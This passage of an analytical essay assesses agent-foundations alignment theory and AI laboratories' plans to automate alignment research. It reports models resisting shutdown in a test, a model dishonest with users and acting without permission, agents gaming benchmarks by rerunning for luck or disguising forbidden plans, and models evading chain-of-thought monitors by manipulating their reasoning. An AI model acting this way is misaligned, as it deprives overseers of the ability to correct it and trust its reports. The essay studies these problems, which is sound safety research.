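The definition of the failure also came from theory. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path through the game, that it pursues some goal or that it follows a rule without one. The agent has misgeneralised if the goal explains its path better but it still earns little reward. Laurent Orseau, who had helped develop this distinction between agents and "devices", worked on the experiments.

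So theory did shape this research, though the ideas came more from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, and the discussion around it than from Goodhart's law, which Manheim credited. Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, and that objective differs from the one its developers intended. Machine-learning researchers already knew that systems learn to rely on misleading features of their training data. Without the theorists, they might well have found the coin result later and thought it less important.

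The link from worries about deception to research on how neural networks work internally is the weakest. People would want to understand neural networks even if no AI could ever deceive anyone, and Manheim offers no evidence about what the researchers would have done without those worries. He also chose his examples from among the successes, so they cannot show how often ideas from agent foundations lead to useful work.

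### Impossibility results

A proof that some kind of design must fail is useful even if theorists never complete the theory around it. Suppose engineers have ten possible designs for a safe off switch, exactly one works, and testing each takes three researcher-years. Testing the designs in random order until they find the one that works would take 16.5 researcher-years on average. A theorem that rules out six of the bad designs cuts this to 7.5, although it does not identify the good one.

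Such a theorem can also suggest designs it doesn't apply to. Thorstad lists six conditions that Thornley's result assumes. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, and it must predict its own later choices when making earlier ones. The theorem doesn't apply to agents with no preference between a longer and a shorter life, like those that Cullen and colleagues trained. In this case, the theory clearly led to the later work.

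*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and argues that a safe agent needs the three features in its title. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Its utilities are non-Archimedean if some values outrank others, no matter how much of the lesser value is available. If the argument is right, designers can rule out any agent that lacks even one of these features.

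Exact requirements also stay useful, because they let later researchers see how much remains to be done. Ten years after Soares and colleagues wrote down what an agent must do to accept correction, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* used a version of their list to judge earlier work and found that it met the requirements only in part. The paper's own guarantee is exact for a single decision, but over longer periods it only limits the chance of a violation, provided the agent's errors in learning and planning are small.

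### Other things a theory can leave behind

*How To Choose A Subproblem*, by an alignment researcher, says that working on part of a larger problem gives a researcher scientific information, practice and strategic information. The practice trains people who can later judge others' theories or resume work during a pause in AI development.

Some of the scientific information comes as better descriptions of what might go wrong. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, still uses the vocabulary of Hubinger and colleagues. It distinguishes a system that exploits a flaw in its reward from one that has taken on the wrong goal, and treats the second as the step towards planned deception. In "deceptive alignment", a system with the wrong goal behaves well as a strategy. An engineer who has this description can test for that behaviour. The pessimists reply, correctly, that describing a problem does not solve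 it. That is why the in-between curve seems more plausible than the straight line.

A half-finished theory gives more strategic information, and is worth much more, if the finished half is the hard one. Suppose a theory has an easy part with a 90% chance of success and a hard part with a 20% chance, and each takes four years. Theorists who start with the easy part spend 7.6 years on average before they finish or give up. Those who start with the hard part spend 4.8 years on average, with the same chance of completing the whole theory.

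Repeated failure can also persuade people to slow AI development. One commenter added to Wentworth's parable a friend who tries to have the trip cancelled, and another who finds stopgaps to give Alice more time. But the harder people have tried, the stronger the evidence from their failure. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hopeless. If a large field would have an 80% chance of solving an easy problem within ten years, its failure raises the probability that the problem is hopeless from 50% to 83%. If five people would have only a 20% chance, their failure raises it to 56%.

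Theorems about shutdown are not yet strong evidence for a slowdown either. Thorstad points out that, to be strong evidence, they would have to show that agents resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back most goals, so an agent would resist shutdown in that case only if it cared little about human welfare or if something else outweighed that concern.

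Experiments can mislead in the opposite way. Thorstad describes a test in which Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models, partway through a set of mathematics problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown 88–95% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. A theorem does not depend on how an instruction is worded, but it may describe agents that nobody builds.

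An unfinished theory can also do harm by helping people build more powerful AI. Manheim considers this research among the least likely to do so, but one commenter who otherwise agreed with him had kept several ideas private for over a year for fear that they would. A theory of how an agent should plan can help somebody build a better planner.

### If the first dangerous AIs are not language models

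Theorists often say that their results will outlast today's systems. A mathematician who replied to Manheim expects alignment problems to arrive in waves, beginning with how to stop language models from saying offensive things. He thinks intuition will be of little use in the later waves, as it was for physicists studying very small scales, and that agent foundations will be one of the few guides left.

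Empirical research may last longer than this suggests. People can test an AI's behaviour without knowing how it works, so they could run the same tests on a very different system. But a test that detects flattery in language models might not predict how another kind of mind behaves. Trustworthy language models could also help supervise their successors. However, methods that depend on reading an AI's reasoning in English would not work on a system that doesn't reason in English.

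A result is more likely to survive if it assumes little about how the machine works:

| Partial result | What it assumes | If AI systems change |
|---|---|---|
| The four mechanisms of Goodhart's law | Something optimises an imperfect measure | Very likely to survive |
| Definition of goal misgeneralisation | A goal explains the system's behaviour better than a fixed rule | Likely to survive |
| Fixed rewards for shutdown fail | The agent maximises expected value | Survives only for such agents |
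| Measured curves of over-optimised reward | A particular way of training language models | Researchers must measure them again |

The general results in the upper rows are more durable but give less detail about any particular system. Another of Manheim's commenters explained that agent foundations has mostly studied ideal agents because the mathematics for messier ones, such as companies, markets and language models, does not exist yet. Results about ideal agents could therefore fail for a messy new kind of AI as easily as for a language model.

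One change of this sort has already happened. In the original theory, Hubinger and colleagues described a system that explicitly searches for ways to reach its objective. Langosco and colleagues later demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in small agents that played video games, and people now apply the idea to language models. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) dropped the requirement of explicit search and defined the failure for any system that learns. The broad description of the danger has survived better than the specific account of its mechanism.

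## Will AI researchers be set to work on theory? The laboratories' plans

A half-finished theory is useful to AI researchers only if somebody asks them to continue it. In the comments on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that the leaders of a few AI companies may make this decision. If they do not respect a line of research, their AI systems will probably never work on it, and the people who prepared it will have wasted their time. So theorists need credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would make AI safer.

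He allowed for two exceptions. AI agents might see the value of a neglected subject themselves and persuade their managers to spend computing power on it, or companies might give agents so much freedom that they would not need permission.

### Can theorists direct AI researchers themselves?

John Wentworth replied that outsiders can use the models on sale. He argued that no company has much of a lead, and that only one of them has to keep selling a model close to the best. Theorists already use such models for their own research agendas without anyone's approval.

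Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies have far more computing power than anyone else. Once AI systems can do research, he expects companies to devote more of that power to their own projects than to customers, which would leave outsiders unable to compete. He was also thinking of a race, in which speeding up theorists' work does not help if somebody builds a catastrophic AI before they finish. Wentworth doubted that every company would stop selling to outsiders, and that alignment research would run short of computing power. Building models and using them take different skills, he said, so developers should profit from continuing to serve customers.

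Thane Ruthenis described how sales might stop anyway. A model could become so useful for hacking that its seller would face lawsuits and political pressure. It could also become so good at business that its developer would earn more by hiring people to found start-ups with it than by selling it. Less drastically, companies might sell only to large, vetted customers. Ruthenis hoped that some organisation friendly to safety research would arrange early access and share it with trusted researchers.

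He added that a short delay matters more when progress speeds up. If models' usefulness for research doubles once a year, outsiders who wait three months for each new model work with one that is 84% as useful as the newest. If usefulness doubles every month, their model is an eighth as useful.

### What outsiders could use in 2026

The events of 2026 partly support each side. Ruthenis's hacking scenario began in August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and confined it to more secure research environments. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra about a month later, so the hacking abilities alone did not end public access.

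The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, never reached the public. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by employees, and release to everyone else. OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow down releases. Employees therefore get each model before outsiders do, and the wait may be getting longer.

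The wait matters most for abilities that theorists particularly need. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained to work for long periods on difficult, open-ended problems. Only some employees could use it. When it failed in ways that the company's tests had not anticipated, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. The model that solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in October was not on sale either.

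But Wentworth's argument needs only one company to be selling. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi thought had a clear edge among the most capable models. thezvi then suggested that Anthropic respond to OpenAI's restraint by releasing no larger model until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. This is a more serious problem for Wentworth, who had answered Teixeira that "labs" are not a single actor. If companies agree to hold models back, outsiders could lose access to all the newest ones at once. Theorists would fall behind only if the companies kept using those models themselves, so anyone who designs such an agreement should ask about internal use as well as sales.

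### What the work would cost

Access also has to be affordable. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher there uses AI agents worth more than $600 a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000. Twenty outside theorists who each spent $600 a day for 250 working days a year would spend $3 million, somewhat less than their salaries in the earlier example. At $7,000 a day, they would spend $35 million. A theory group with a good grant could therefore match a typical OpenAI researcher's use of agents, but probably not that of the heaviest users.

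Theorists also need less computing power than experimenters. To test each idea, for example, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers had to train a model on a specialised chip for about half an hour. A theorist's agents mostly need to think and perhaps run a proof checker. Wentworth's doubt that computing power will be the limit is therefore more convincing for theory than for most safety research. Teixeira's worry about relative speed still applies, because the companies' own research would speed up too.

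A company that wanted to support theory could do so with a small share of its resources. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If the organisation had 1,000 people (an invented number), one per cent of the agents' time would come to 31 agent-years every year. Human theorists doing MIRI's sort of research have done roughly 45 person-years of work in a decade. A year of an agent's time is worth far less than a theorist's at present, because agents handle vague problems badly and need supervision. Even so, a company could change the scale of the field at negligible expense.

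### The place of theory in OpenAI's plans

In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It meant to build an AI researcher first, which would presumably have produced any deep theory the work required. OpenAI now has a similar plan to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that can work on both deep learning and alignment.

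In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached a halfway point, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In agent theory, defining the task is usually most of the work. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It classified only a minimal share of its agents' output as high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

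So far, Jurkovic has been right that human leaders would decide, and his hope that agents might take up theory by themselves has little support. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, meaning that a system may not apply the values it learned in training to situations unlike its training. He writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of this and that people seem unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI to help. For now, he considers the ability to test alignment methods arguably more important than the methods themselves.

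Pachocki wants automated research to produce new "insights, algorithms and theories". But theory comes later in the plan, and it may not be the kind that MIRI's researchers had in mind. A theory of generalisation would describe how trained networks extend what they have learned, whereas agent foundations is meant to apply to any agent. Neither of OpenAI's September essays mentions agent foundations.

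The two subjects overlap. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI tries to do what people ask, from value alignment, whether it keeps to broad principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long term, and he wants future systems to keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is watching. Soares has worried for years that a system's abilities will extend to new situations but its good behaviour will not. A theorist who presented her work as an answer to that problem would have a better chance at OpenAI than one who presented it as a theory of embedded agents.

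She could also point to a weakness in Pachocki's plan. Without a theory, he relies mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which monitors read the reasoning that models write out before they act. OpenAI tries not to train models on how that reasoning looks, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. He reports that the method is becoming less dependable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and actions that OpenAI has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes to repair the method and combine it with monitors that read a network's internal activity. That is a sensible use of the next year or two, but a company that expects to lose its main substitute for a theory has a strong reason to put some of its agents to work on one now.

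Pachocki also writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but gives priority to AI that improves AI and to automated alignment research. A month later the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts. Evidently models can become much better at mathematics even when it isn't the top priority, and agent theorists who have precisely stated conjectures will benefit without having to persuade anyone to make it one.

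A slowdown is unlikely to free computing power for theory. After OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power that its training experiments used on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but a 17.2% rise on other models made up about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that computing power will naturally move to other uses when new controls restrict it. During a longer slowdown, somebody would have to reserve a share for theory.

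### Theory in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

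The guidelines consist of engineering, testing and management. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists measures such as not rewarding models that cheat, checking whether models can tell that they are being tested, keeping tamper-proof records, pausing a run automatically when monitors raise an alarm, collecting dissenting opinions and requiring approval from senior leaders. None of these measures depends on a theorem. thezvi thought the list would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries, which agent theorists share, was that listing risks one by one covers only those somebody has thought of.

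A safety case can depend on theory much more directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out four claims that a developer would have to defend for a system trained by debate:

1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
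3. Continued training after release keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

A theorem can support the second claim, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to provide one in their work on debate, but experiments would have to support the first. The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. A system that makes one mistake in every thousand answers will make about a thousand in a million, and the developer has to show that even the worst thousand mistakes would be tolerable. That may be possible for a research assistant whose work people check, but it would be very hard for a system that could do irreversible harm with one action.

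The developer also has to assume that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough, and no theorem about the game can establish that.

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues call this kind of reasoning an "incentives" argument, so the idea is familiar inside at least one large company. DeepMind also maintains the open library of formal conjectures that Epoch used for its mathematics test. Neither fact shows that DeepMind will assign AI researchers to agent theory, but a company that already reasons this way would know how to use a theorem about incentives.

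Safety cases are probably the easiest way for theorists to gain a company's attention. A developer who writes one has to state its assumptions, and a theorist can then show that an assumption is false or that a conclusion does not follow. The theorist can do this without a finished theory or a large share of the company's computing power.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has published more than its rivals about AI systems that do alignment research. In March 2026 Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduces safety failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. The study of weak teachers and strong students followed in April, and Anthropic said that it suggested automating "this kind of research" was already practical. In August Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how far that goes, on ten failures:

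| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
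| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to correct a small open model. They shared a forum and a leaderboard, and each read the others' results before its next attempt. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitoring program compared the paper with the code. The agents were not allowed to copy good behaviour from themselves or any stronger model.

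Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, on three to five benchmarks per failure. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score to uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. Counting uneven results against a method matters because agents that optimised a single benchmark produced methods that did not work elsewhere. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

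The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better in nearly all the simulated conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour.

### The comparison with human researchers

The 28 human researchers had worked on AI safety for at least a year, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Together they proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average search of 6.4 hours.

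The size of the agents' lead depends on whether they are compared with the average or the best human proposal. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the six human proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could test and improve their ideas.

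The agents also benefited from luck, because their result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the luckiest would score about 8 points too high. Of 1,601 methods, Chen and colleagues judged 39 to be cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method to try for a better score. "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model," one agent wrote. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became the reported result for any failure.

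Chen and colleagues list further caveats. The benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and nobody tested whether the improvements would last through more training on other tasks. The human participants may not have been the strongest alignment researchers, and people at the leading companies may have more incentive, resources and time to develop ideas. The check on general ability was also loose. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the test samples were too small for drops of that size to count as failing the check.

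### Which research the study shows AI systems can do

The study is good evidence that AI systems can search for training methods when people have already described a failure and built reliable ways to measure it. Chen and colleagues chose the failures, read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark, and rejected benchmarks that did not measure what they wanted, so the agents never had to decide what deception is.

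The agents also stayed close to the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, and on power seeking 95% used one family of methods. In a trial on sycophancy, removing the survey of earlier research cut the score from about 29% of the gap to 21%, although one run of each kind is weak evidence. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the judge rated the agents' ideas as more novel than the human ones. In the simulated conversations, the winning novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

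This counts against Jurkovic's hope that agents might discover a neglected subject on their own, because agents that follow the dominant literature will find very little about agent foundations in it. A company would have to tell them to work on the subject, or require them to look for unusual ideas, and then somebody would have to judge what they found.

In an experiment closer to the theorists' own problem, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap on the automated audits. The released Opus, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic says it might eventually want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

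That is robust delegation in practice, but the experiment tests only a mild form of it. The successor was barely stronger, and people could audit both models. In the main study the audits were an independent check, but here they were also the score that Sonnet was trying to raise. Demski and Garrabrant asked how an agent can trust a successor it cannot check in this way.

### Plans that follow the scores

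Companies have good reasons to begin with problems that a benchmark can measure, and Carlsmith would begin there too. The risk is that they never move on to other problems. Pachocki says that present training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify, and a research programme can become lopsided in the same way. A manager who can report that agents closed 85% of a gap will find it easier to ask for more computing power than one whose agents produced a doubtful definition of "goal".

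Chen and colleagues describe two ways their approach could fall behind. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models, so agents have nothing to optimise. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and testing a correction would take many long runs, whereas the agents in the study tried hundreds of half-hour runs. Progress on alignment could then slow while progress on capability, where feedback is easier to get, continues. Chen and colleagues also cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets their errors pass.

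That argument gives companies a reason besides lack of interest to be slow in assigning agents to theory. More agents could make the problem worse. In another of its studies, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. A company that put a thousand agents on agent theory now would get more theory than its people could judge.

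The laboratories' published attempts to automate alignment research have so far used only scored tasks. OpenAI's mathematical work comes closest to theory, and there the proof checker Lean took the place of a benchmark by verifying many of the proofs. When Kirgis and colleagues, working outside the companies, gave agents open-ended questions, the agents did all the engineering but drew unsound conclusions.

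Theory groups outside the laboratories could try to do better. Anthropic and Zhang and colleagues have both released the software that runs their automated researchers, and a group could adapt either to a model it pays for. It would have to replace the benchmarks. For exact conjectures, it could use Lean. For definitions, it could ask the agents to find absurd consequences and have a theorist read the results, which would limit the agents to as many results as one person could read.
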